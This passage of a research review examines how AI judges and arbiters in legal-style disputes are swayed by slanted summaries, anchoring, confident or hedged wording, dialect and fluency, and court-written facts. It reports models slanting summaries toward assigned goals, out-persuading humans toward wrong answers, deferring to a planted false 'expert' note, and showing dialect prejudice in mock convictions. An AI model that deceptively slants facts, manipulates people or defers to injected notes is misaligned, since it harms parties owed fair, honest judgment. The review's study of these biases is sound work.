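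The models kept almost all the facts, including 99.6% of the unfavorable ones with the neutral instruction and 98.5% with the goal. The presentation changed more. Giannouris and colleagues compared the position of each favorable fact with that of each unfavorable one and found that, with the goal, the favorable fact came first in roughly 11 more of every 100 pairs. They also scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favored the goal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average score was 0.20 higher with the goal, equivalent to one fact in five moving from neutral to favorable wording. In one summary of the insurance plan, a yearly maximum cost of 8,900 dollars became "just $8,900".

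The slant could mislead people. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which instruction had produced which. In 56% of their judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, they picked the goal-driven summary as giving a better impression than the facts justified. For the 25 pairs with the lowest scores, the figure was 14%.

The models distorted legal scenarios very little, and for most models the average effect was near zero. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that legal topics make models more cautious. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were writing summaries for legal decision-makers rather than pleadings, and an instruction to win a case might have a stronger effect than a goal like raising enrolment.

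In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. The models wrote as a judge, as an attorney for either side (the prosecutor or defence attorney in criminal cases), or with no role. Summaries written as an attorney included fewer of the facts than those written as a judge or without a role.

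Cho and colleagues' figures for which facts the models chose only weakly support their conclusion that the models select facts to suit the role. In criminal cases, the defence attorney's summaries included facts that helped the defendant 1.2 to 4.1 percentage points more often than facts that hurt him, depending on which model did the scoring. The gap was larger, about 4.8 points, when the model had no role. The instructions also told the attorneys to present arguments for their client and the facts that supported them, so a shorter list of facts is unsurprising.

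Yet three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a clear slant when they read the summaries of ten cases. They rated all the summaries o1 wrote as a defence attorney as favorable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of those it wrote as a prosecutor. Since the choice of facts hardly differed between the two roles, the slant probably came from the arguments and the wording, which fits the results of *JANUS*.

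These experiments start from a complete set of facts, but a landlord decides what to tell the model. If he doesn't mention the old paint, the draft won't either, however honest the model is. If he does mention it, the model may keep the fact but put it near the end in mild words.

Neither team gave its summaries to an arbiter, so we don't know how much these slants would change a verdict. Seojin Hwang and colleagues did measure verdicts in their Supreme Court experiment, but they used small models and changed the narration's emphasis rather than removing a specific fact.

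### Asking for more

A party can exaggerate the sum it claims as well as the facts. People tend to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In Chapman and Bornstein's *The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (1996), mock jurors awarded an average of about $1,000 when an injured patient asked for $100, and about $440,000 when the patient asked for $5 million.

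Some of that increase may be reasonable, because people with worse injuries usually ask for more. But in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), a number with no bearing on the case also affected legal professionals' decisions. They rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter, and those who rolled a nine gave about eight months on average, while those who rolled a three gave about five.

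Language models also anchor on earlier evaluations, at least when they give scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models evaluated pieces of work with or without information about an earlier evaluation. This information shifted the scores of seven models. The shifts ranged from 0.09 to 0.71 standard deviations of the scores. If a model's awards in deposit disputes had a standard deviation of 200 euros, shifts of this size would equal 18 to 142 euros. A warning against anchoring did not reduce the overall effect.

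That experiment resembles a mediator seeing its own earlier proposal more than an arbiter reading a party's claim. The earlier score came from an evaluation, so a model had some reason to rely on it, while a landlord's claim comes from someone who wants the money. A model might rightly discount the claim for that reason, or its answer might still move towards the claimed number.

Large random differences between awards make the effect of a claim harder to measure. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports a test of whether the defendant's prestige mattered, in which no figure was suggested to the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded between $20 million and $325 million, and ChatGPT 5 Thinking awarded between $8 million and $35 million.

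The deposit dispute probably leaves less room for anchoring, because the painter's quote gives the arbiter a figure with a reason behind it and the landlord can't claim more than the 2,000 euros he holds. He has more to gain by choosing which quote to submit. If he gets quotes from three painters and submits only the highest, he has exaggerated the cost with a genuine document.

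## Are parties who sound certain believed more?

In the deposit dispute, the landlord writes "definitely" where the tenant writes "I think". Linguists call words like "definitely", "clearly" and "undoubtedly" boosters, and expressions like "I think", "might" and "perhaps" hedges.

### Witnesses who hedge

For *Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) studied how witnesses talk by taping every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, during the summer of 1974, which gave them more than 150 hours of courtroom speech. Lind and O'Barr also worked with Erickson and Johnson on an experiment about witnesses' credibility. Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020), in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, summarise its result as showing that witnesses who hedge more lose credibility. Researchers call a style with many hedges and hesitations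 "powerless speech". In a simulated trial, *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) found that speakers who rarely hedged or hesitated seemed the most authoritative, and that hedges and hesitations also affected listeners' views about guilt.

People don't always trust hedged claims less. Kreiss and colleagues cite research in which hedging made journalists and scientists seem more trustworthy, perhaps because readers expect them to know the limits of their evidence. That reason may not apply to a tenant, who is expected to know what happened in the bedroom.

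Sounding certain is also risky for a witness. Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that an error damages a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant witness's. Once listeners know about the error, the hesitant witness can seem more credible than the confident one.

### When certainty is evidence

A speaker is calibrated if their claims are right about as often as their wording suggests. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) measured this for two language models that answered factual questions. Answers containing phrases such as "I am confident" were right 80% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. Answers containing phrases such as "not sure" were right 28% and 30% of the time. Sounding sure gave these models no advantage, so their tone was useful evidence of whether they were right.

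Suppose an arbiter thinks a claim has probability *q* of being true. Let *a* be the probability that the speaker says "definitely" when the claim is true, and *b* the probability that they say it when the claim is false. Then:

*P*(true, given "definitely") = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

Suppose *q* is 50%. If a neighbour with no stake in the dispute uses "definitely" for 60% of true claims and 15% of false ones, the word raises the probability to 80%. If the landlord uses it for 90% of his claims, whether or not they are true, the probability stays at 50%. His certainty shows only that he wants the money, and the arbiter already knew that.

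Feigning certainty is easy, and language models are good at it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46% of the time and paid human persuaders 35% of the time. Their analysis of the texts suggests that the model was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. Its influence weakened over repeated questions, but an arbiter may deal with a party only once and so never learn how far to trust that party's certainty.

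### Hedged answers and model judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMBER, the best-known benchmark of how language models react to certainty. Its first part contains 2,000 items, each with a question, a reference answer and an answer for the judge to mark as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added common boosters or hedges to the answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. The table shows the share of 844 correct answers, all originally from GPT-4, that each judge accepted.

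| Judge | Plain | With boosters | With hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers when they contained a hedge. Boosters, words that express certainty, didn't improve results with any judge and slightly worsened them with four. Sounding certain therefore gave no advantage, while hedging lowered acceptance by every judge except GPT-4-turbo, which slightly favoured hedged answers over plain ones.

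Larger models were generally less sensitive to hedging, but GPT-4o's accuracy still fell 19 points on GPT-4's correct answers. It fell only 6.6 points on correct answers from another system, Newbing, so the size of the penalty also depends on the text. Hedges did help GPT-4o spot wrong answers, raising the share of GPT-4's mistakes it caught from 82% to 89%. But GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes than it gave correct answers, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy in judging GPT-4's answers fell from about 91% to 76%.

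The judges had the reference answer, which makes the penalty for hedging harder to defend. Still, some hedged answers began with phrases like "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict judge might reasonably not count these as answers.

Nine human judges in the same study weren't affected, scoring 87.3% on plain and boosted answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This seems to conflict with the courtroom research, but the human judges also had a reference answer, which jurors don't have. An arbiter of contested facts is more like a juror in this respect, so the human result may not carry over to disputes.

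### Two accounts that contradict each other

EMBER's second part is closer to a dispute, because the judge sees a correct and an incorrect response to the same instruction and must pick the correct one. Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge picked the correct response.

| Judge | Both plain | Only the correct one hedged | Only the wrong one boosted | Correct one hedged, wrong one boosted | Both hedged |
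|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 84.1% | 52.2% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 90.4% | 75.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 95.1% | 90.3% | 93.1% |

The penalty on hedges remained, though for GPT-4o it was much smaller than in the first part. All three judges did better when the wrong response contained a booster such as "definitely". If disputes work the same way, an honest tenant who hedges is most at risk from a landlord who states a falsehood plainly, without a booster. Insistence also backfired in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, where narrators who protested their innocence got more blame.

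Answer length may also matter. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), judges chose between a true answer and a persuasive false one. Most of the judges were least likely to confidently choose the false answer when the answers were 90 to 120 words long. One explanation the paper offers is that very short answers contain too little detail to compare, while long ones leave more room for rhetoric.

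### Hedging in a job interview

Hedged answers also score lower when there is no reference answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025), seven models scored a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions on a five-point scale. The two answers had the same content, but the hedged ones averaged 2.610 and the confident ones 3.276, so hedging lowered the score by about 20%. The 25.6% in the abstract seems to be how much higher the confident answers scored.

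The models' explanations often gave reasons other than tone for the lower scores. They cited missing detail in 90% of the hedged interviews and 80% of the confident ones, even though the substance was the same. An operator who reads such an explanation might not notice that tone had influenced the score.

An employer could argue that clear communication is part of the job, so some of the penalty for hedging may be fair. That argument doesn't apply to an arbiter, because how a tenant talks doesn't affect who damaged a wall. Some social groups also hedge more than others, so the penalty would hurt them more.

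### Has the penalty shrunk?

Nobody appears to have repeated EMBER on the models of 2026, so we don't know whether they still penalise hedges. Tests of related cues have had mixed results.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as judges of paired answers. They sent each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and counted only changes above that rate. By this measure, swapping the order of the two answers had changed 21% of GPT-4o's verdicts, but it changed at most 6% for the newer models. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone, such as anger or sadness, still changed verdicts, and the effect was no weaker than in 2024. The penalty on hedges could therefore have nearly disappeared, as the effect of answer order has,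 or persisted, as the effect of tone has.

Certainty helped in another experiment. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether an AI agent had completed a computing task. The judges could inspect the agent's work, for example by querying a database. Brown and colleagues then added a false note saying a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict "with confidence". The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the effect grew steadily as the wording went from "might" to "definitely".

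The speaker's role probably explains why certainty helped here and not in EMBER. In EMBER, the confident words were part of the answer being judged, while in Brown and colleagues' experiment they came from somebody who seemed to have no stake in the result. A landlord can't easily seem neutral, but he can attach a letter from a builder who writes that the plaster was "definitely" sound. The arbiter may then treat the builder as neutral even though the landlord chose and paid him.

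The judges had often found the right answer. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but deferred to the expert and failed the work anyway. Three other models classified the harmful flips and attributed 67% of Sonnet 4.6's to this kind of deference. So better evidence may not protect a tenant if the arbiter reads it correctly but still gives in to a confident expert.

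### Experts, majorities and prestige

A party can also make a claim sound certain by appealing to what other people think. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) created many versions of true and false claims. One version said that "it is widely acknowledged" that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas. Others cited an unnamed authority or called him "renowned".

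De Lima and colleagues describe these versions as equivalent, but "widely acknowledged" adds a claim about what other people believe, which could itself be false. A landlord who writes that "any painter would tell you the plaster was sound" makes a similar claim without naming a painter the arbiter could ask.

De Lima and colleagues also collected 2,400 judgments from people about whether such claims were accurate. The wording had no reliable effect on how often people accepted true claims. It had a statistically weak effect on false claims, but only among people who said they knew the topic well. Those people accepted 66% of false claims even in the original wording. We can learn little about ordinary arbiters from the experiments with models, because the models had been deliberately trained to be lenient towards particular wordings.

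Claims about what a majority thinks seem to sway current models much less than they swayed earlier ones. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. None of the five 2026 models met their criterion for bias, which was a change in at least 5 of 100 verdicts beyond noise. One reply from Claude Sonnet 5.5 included the statement "popularity is not a measure of accuracy".

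Expert labels have had more influence. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, found that models preferred answers labelled as written by an expert to those labelled as written by a human, and least preferred those labelled as written by a language model. Brown and colleagues' note also had the most effect when it was attributed to a domain expert and the least when it was attributed to another language model.

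But invented citations can backfire. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Attaching an invented citation to the better answer cut the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 41%. Some of the citations were implausible, so it may have been reasonable to count them against the answer.

### What an honest doubt costs

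Suppose the tenant told the landlord in spring that the plaster was loose, and moved out in September. The tenant remembers the conversation but not the month, and writes, "I think it was in March, but it might have been April." The landlord writes, "The tenant never mentioned it." Both months are long before September, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. But a model that penalises hedges might treat doubt about the month as doubt about whether the conversation happened.

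If the 600 euros for the damaged wall depended on this alone, and the arbiter made errors at EMBER's rates for paired responses, admitting the doubt would cost an honest tenant an average of 30 euros with GPT-4o (5 percentage points of 600 euros) and about 180 euros with Llama-3-8B. These figures are only rough illustrations, because EMBER used instructions such as converting seconds to milliseconds, where the judge could work out the right answer.

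The penalty for hedging gives the tenant a reason to write "on 14 March" instead. If the landlord can prove that he was abroad that day, the tenant will look like a liar, and Tenney's findings suggest that the false precision will hurt the tenant's case more than the hedge would have. But in a documents-only procedure, perhaps nobody will check the date, so the tenant might get away with it.

An arbiter could reasonably treat a vague date as a mild sign of honesty, since somebody who invents a conversation can just as easily invent an exact date for it. But if arbiters rewarded vagueness, dishonest parties would learn to be vague.

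### Ask how they know, not how sure they are

Telling the judge to ignore tone helps only partly. Lee and colleagues tried several prompting methods, some of which made the judges more robust, but none solved the problem. Kharchenko and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the penalty in interviews. Results varied by model, and in some the bias persisted or grew.

Warnings did better against the false expert note. A single line telling Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. However, the note had also corrected 30% of the judge's wrong verdicts, and the warning reduced this to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what the false note would look like, so a general warning would probably work less well. Their checklist, which made the judge cite specific evidence for each requirement, cut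 the share of correct verdicts overturned only from 18% to 16%, because the judge usually had the evidence already.

Another option is to change what the arbiter reads. For every contested claim, an operator could ask each party whether they saw it themselves, heard it from someone or worked it out, and whether they have a document. The system would then give the arbiter each claim and its basis in plain words, leaving out "definitely" and "I think". The tenant's entry would record that the tenant took part in the conversation, that it happened in March or April, and that the tenant has no written record. The landlord, who claims the plaster was sound, would have to say whether he had ever examined it.

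EMBER gives some indirect support for this idea. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.1% when both responses contained hedges and 93.3% when both were plain, so giving the parties the same tone may remove most of the penalty. But nobody seems to have tested questions about the basis of claims in disputes. Rewriting the parties' accounts is also risky, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a change of viewpoint alone can flip verdicts.

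Parties can also lie about the basis of a claim, but a specific statement like "I examined the plaster in January" could be checked against a calendar or a witness's account, which isn't possible with a word like "definitely". Removing tone also loses information when the speaker is neutral and calibrated, so an operator might standardise only the parties' words and leave the neighbour's intact.

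## Do dialect and writing skill affect who is believed?

A party can be at a disadvantage even when nobody misreports or slants the facts. Suppose the tenant writes in a dialect or a second language, or has never had to set out a claim before, while an experienced letting agent writes for the landlord. The arbiter might misunderstand the tenant's account, or understand it but form a worse impression of the tenant. The tenant might also leave out a fact that a trained person would have included.

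In African American English, "the wall be damp" means that the wall is usually damp, which would help a tenant who says the plaster was already loose. A reader who reads the phrase as a mistake for "the wall is damp" would miss this. An arbiter that understands the phrase could still trust the writer less for using it. A tenant who noticed yellow, flaking paint on moving in might not mention it, because few tenants know that landlords usually pay for ordinary wear.

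### The same message in two dialects

Linguists use the matched guise technique to test whether listeners judge speakers by dialect. They play listeners the same message in two dialects and ask what they think of each speaker. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

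They started with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English that had the same meaning. One tweet about bad dreams includes the words "they be feelin too real", and its partner has "they feel too real". Hofmann and colleagues put each version into a sentence like "A person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. They then compared the probabilities for the two versions. A common way to score an adjective *x* is:

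score(*x*) = average over pairs of log [ *P*(*x*, given the dialect text) / *P*(*x*, given the standard text) ]

A score above zero means the model associates the adjective more with the dialect. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair adds log 2, about 0.69, to the sum. The prompts never mention race and the two texts mean the same thing, so the difference must come from the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues used several wordings of the sentence because small changes in a prompt can shift the probabilities.

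The tests covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans directly, GPT-4's top adjectives were all positive and included "intelligent" and "ambitious". An operator who checks for prejudice by asking the model about named groups could therefore miss its prejudice against the dialect.

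Hofmann and colleagues also ran imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models chose to convict 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In prompts where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

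These trials are weak evidence of how often a real arbiter would reach the wrong verdict. The texts were tweets unrelated to any crime, so a careful judge would have acquitted everyone. Models that convict 62% of people on no evidence are completing a sentence rather than weighing a case. The gap still matters, because dialect could decide a case that the documents don't settle.

The results also suggest that misunderstanding a dialect and being prejudiced against its speakers are separate problems. Larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones but showed stronger prejudice against its speakers. Training with human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's answers, improved what models said about African Americans when the group was named, but had no clear effect on the associations they made with the dialect.

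People have the same prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment by King and colleagues in which listeners trusted a Black speaker's alibi less when he gave it in African American English.

### Later tests

Newer models still show the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini on the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation. When they rated the tweets one at a time, the standard versions scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones, although most of the differences were small to moderate.

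The gap widened when the models rated both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger, though some versions of Llama did not show the increase. This is worrying for disputes, because an arbiter usually reads two accounts and has to choose between them. But the effect may be weaker in a real case. The paired tweets differed only in dialect, so the models had no other basis for comparing them, whereas the landlord's and the tenant's accounts also differ in content.

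The traits in Kondapally and colleagues' study also don't include honesty. The largest effects were on articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which partly describe how closely a text follows standard English. A model could rate the tenant's statement as less articulate and still believe it.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, studied a setting closer to the deposit dispute. They had ten open models assess people as prospective tenants, neighbours and roommates from 260 statements, each in four varieties of English. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English, and Pidgin generally did worst. Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, did better than standard American English in tenant screening but worse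 when the models assessed neighbours and roommates.

The models can't simply be penalising signs that a person is Nigerian, since Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English had opposite effects in tenant screening. The prestige of the variety seems to matter too. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, so they may not match how Nigerians write, although two native speakers checked them. Abdullah and Orji also measured the probabilities of adjectives, not decisions about tenancies.

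One experiment found that dialect helped users. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences on sensitive topics such as religion and politics. The models almost never refused when the request was in African American English or Singapore English, and their answers were slightly closer to the Wikipedia text than when the request was in standard English. Saying "I'm Black" in standard English made refusals more common. But the dialect appeared only in a short instruction, and the sentence to complete was in standard English, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model would understand or trust a page of testimony in dialect. Haq and Saldías also cite research by Deas and colleagues, who found that models often distort the sentiment of texts in African American English.

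### When the file says who somebody is

Two experiments on legal decisions changed facts about a person but not how the text was written. For *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues built 177,100 case descriptions from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or education, and asked 16 models for a prison sentence. They excluded cases where the detail could be legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation could be in a bribery case.

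In the main test, Hu and colleagues set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible. Changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments on average, although this figure includes any remaining random variation. They then counted how many of 96 details had a statistically significant effect on each model. Chance alone would produce about ten at the 10% threshold, and 14 of the 15 models had significantly more than that. When household registration mattered, models tended to give longer sentences to people registered as rural, as previous research had found Chinese courts do. Newer and larger models were no less biased, and more accurate models were more biased.

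That last result makes sense if the models learn from past judgments, since copying judges more closely also means copying their prejudices. But none of the models copied the judges well. The sentences they gave differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so the test is better evidence of the models' biases than of how a competent arbiter would perform.

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an eight-page transcript of a fictional sexual assault trial. The defendant was either Black or White, and either a landscaper or a dentist. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for White defendants as for Black ones, and 1.25 times as high for dentists as for landscapers. The bias against White defendants matched that of human mock jurors who had read the same transcript.

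This seems to conflict with the harsher verdicts that Hofmann and colleagues found for speakers of African American English. But the transcript stated the defendant's race, and models often treat a stated race differently from a dialect. The charge probably mattered too, since the models were more likely to see the White defendant as a typical sex offender. So a model that is lenient to Black defendants in one kind of case may not be lenient in others, or to speakers of African American English.

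How a model makes the comparison can reverse the bias. When Sun and colleagues showed o1-preview two transcripts that differed only in the defendant's job, it always picked the landscaper as more likely to be guilty.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models to rate the defendant's credibility. White defendants got lower ratings, which partly explained why the models judged them more likely to be guilty. The ratings did not clearly differ between dentists and landscapers. This is the most direct measurement of credibility in these experiments, but it concerns the defendant's race and job, not their writing. Nobody appears to have taken a complaint, asylum account, benefit application or small claim, changed only its dialect or fluency, and measured whether a model believed it. An arbitration provider could test this on closed cases by having speakers of a dialect rewrite the tenants' statements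 and comparing the awards in euros.

### Writing in a second language

Research on non-native English has mostly measured how well models answer people's requests, rather than whether models believe what people say. A model can give a tenant a poor answer about deposit law and still believe the tenant's account of the dispute, or summarize an account well and then reject it. These experiments still provide evidence about misunderstanding and about how well models help people draft claims.

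For *Native Design Bias* (2024), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers. Five models answered the prompts, once as written and once after an instruction to respond as if to a native or non-native speaker, whichever the writer was. The table shows how often the models were right on tasks with an objectively correct answer.

| Model | Native writers | Non-native writers | Non-native writers, model told so |
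|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 86% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87% | 87% | 63% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 82% |

The writing itself made a difference of about one point at most. Non-native writers even did better when the models inferred the rating a food review implied. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time for them and 77% for native speakers, whose ratings it more often overestimated. However, most of the writers said their English was advanced, so people with basic English may do worse.

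Labelling writers as non-native did more harm than their writing did. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 63% when the instruction identified the writer as non-native, partly because the model answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. It also fell to 63% when the instruction wrongly described native speakers as non-native. An operator who asks the arbiter to bear in mind that the tenant isn't a native speaker could therefore make things worse. This result comes from one old model, but Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side ratings.

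Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied a wider range of fluency. Their dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English versions of requests for help with writing. Most of the variation comes from having a model translate Chinese users' requests into English at different levels of skill in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting). Thirty-four open models answered a sample of 5,000 requests, and another model scored the answers.

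The models rarely reproduced spelling and grammar mistakes in their answers, but they did mirror weak content, organization and vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues conclude that discourse and vocabulary drive the disparity more than surface mistakes do. That fits the style of the answers but not their overall quality, which rose most with skill in content and mechanics. An extra point of skill on a four-point scale raised quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, depending on the type of skill. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

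Some of this gap may reflect lost information. The scoring model was given a good translation of each request, so it could mark down an answer for missing something that the poor translation did not convey. Imitated errors also differ from real learners' errors, and the scores agreed only moderately with human ratings.

### Facts that a trained person would include

When a party leaves out a fact, an arbiter may infer that they are hiding it because it hurts their case. That inference is strong only if the party would probably have mentioned the fact had it helped them. A letting agent usually would, but an inexperienced tenant often wouldn't, so the tenant's silence is much weaker evidence. An arbiter that applies the agent's standard to both will often mistake the tenant's inexperience for dishonesty.

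Experienced parties also learn what an arbiter looks for. A letting agent who files 50 claims a year can see which photographs and phrases succeed, while most tenants file one claim and never learn from it. The experiments above don't measure this effect because they hold a text's meaning fixed to isolate its style, which removes differences in what people know to include.

### What could help?

Translating both parties' accounts into plain standard English before the arbiter reads them should reduce the bias against dialects, because the bias depends on features that the translation removes. But models may translate badly for the people who need it most. Kondapally and colleagues cite a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues on which models consistently scored lower on translation for African American English than for standard English. A model could translate "the wall be damp" as "the wall is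 damp", which loses the meaning that the wall is often damp. If it added "I think", it would expose the tenant to the penalty for hedging. The tenant should therefore approve the translated statement before the arbiter sees it. Tenants with little English can't do that unless the system translates the statement back into their own language.

Translation also preserves names, jobs and addresses, which can signal race and status. An operator could remove the ones that don't matter to the dispute, though the address of a flat is hard to hide in a deposit case.

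Changing the model seems less reliable. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. In side-by-side ratings, the training narrowed the gap for four traits and widened it for the other eight. Telling the model to give both dialects fair ratings often reduced the bias, but the benefit varied with the wording of the instruction and between runs.

AI help with drafting would remove spelling mistakes and some signs of dialect, but it wouldn't necessarily make a weak claim strong. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a disorganized request with little detail will produce a clean draft that still lacks detail, and the model can't add facts the tenant never mentioned, such as yellow paint. Letting agents can use the same tools, and they know better what to ask for.

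Interviews address this problem. A system that asked every tenant what condition the paint was in when they moved in would collect this fact even from tenants who did not know it mattered, and they could answer in a few words without organizing an argument. An operator could then give the arbiter a standard record of the answers instead of the conversation, so that dialect and fluency would have less influence on the decision.

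Spoken interviews risk transcription errors. Abdullah and Orji describe research by Jones and colleagues, who found that official court transcribers misrecorded testimony in African American English often enough to distort the legal record. Speech recognition software has also made more mistakes with some accents, such as Scottish English. A typed interview avoids these errors but excludes people who can't read or write well. An operator might therefore offer both, and read the transcript of a spoken interview back to the speaker.

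Some people would lose even with a good interview. Tenants can't report a fact they never knew, such as the year of the last paint job, and those with few records may have nothing to support an honest answer. People whose language the system handles poorly would also struggle to correct its mistakes, because they would have to do it through the same system. A human interpreter may be their only reliable option.

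## Can court-judgment predictors cope with facts written by one side?

Many courts publish their judgments, so researchers have a large supply of real disputes with known outcomes. In legal judgment prediction, a model reads a description of a case's facts and predicts what the court decided. In most datasets that description comes from the judgment itself, so the court had already settled the contested points before the model read them. A high score therefore may not show that the model could decide a dispute between a landlord and a tenant if they still disagreed about the facts.

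### Facts written after the decision

A court works out what happened from the evidence, then applies the law. Suppose the deposit dispute went to court and an old invoice turned up at the hearing. The judgment might state that the tenant damaged one wall and that nobody had painted the room for ten years. A model that reads that judgment only has to apply the rule about ordinary wear. An arbiter would have had the landlord's photograph and the painter's quote, but no information about the age of the paint.

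A judge also writes up the facts to explain the decision, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Knowledge is Power*, and so has little reason to include evidence that made no difference. The wording sometimes reveals the outcome, so when Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a test from Chinese criminal judgments for *PROSE*, they first had a model remove such expressions.

Researchers don't always recognise the problem. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) introduces a dataset drawn from about 16,000 Indian judgments and presents its facts as realistic input for predictions made before a judge has heard all the arguments. But the annotators took those facts from finished judgments and marked the passages that had significantly influenced the outcome, which nobody could know at that stage.

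Researchers use court-written facts mainly because they are available. Complaints, briefs and court debate records are often not public, according to *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites Medvedeva and McBride's argument that most of the field relies on unrealistic input.

### What a high score means

Suppose a case depends on one contested fact, such as whether the plaster was already loose, and one side must win outright. Let *g* be the probability that a model guesses the court's finding on this fact, and *a* the probability that it applies the law correctly to whatever facts it assumes. Working from the parties' accounts, it predicts the winner with probability:

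accuracy = *ga* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*)

The second term covers cases in which two mistakes cancel out. With court-written facts, *g* is 100% and the accuracy is just *a*. A model that scores 90% on such a dataset would score 66% from the parties' accounts if it guessed the finding correctly 70% of the time, and 50% if it guessed by coin toss. The benchmark measures *a* but not *g*, so it is a better guide to disputes in which the parties agree on the facts and argue only about the law.

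Some forecasters avoid hindsight by using what the parties filed. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset of US class actions that uses the plaintiffs' claims as input. A model trained on many such claims could learn how much plaintiffs usually exaggerate and discount for it, but a plaintiff who exaggerated more than usual would still gain.

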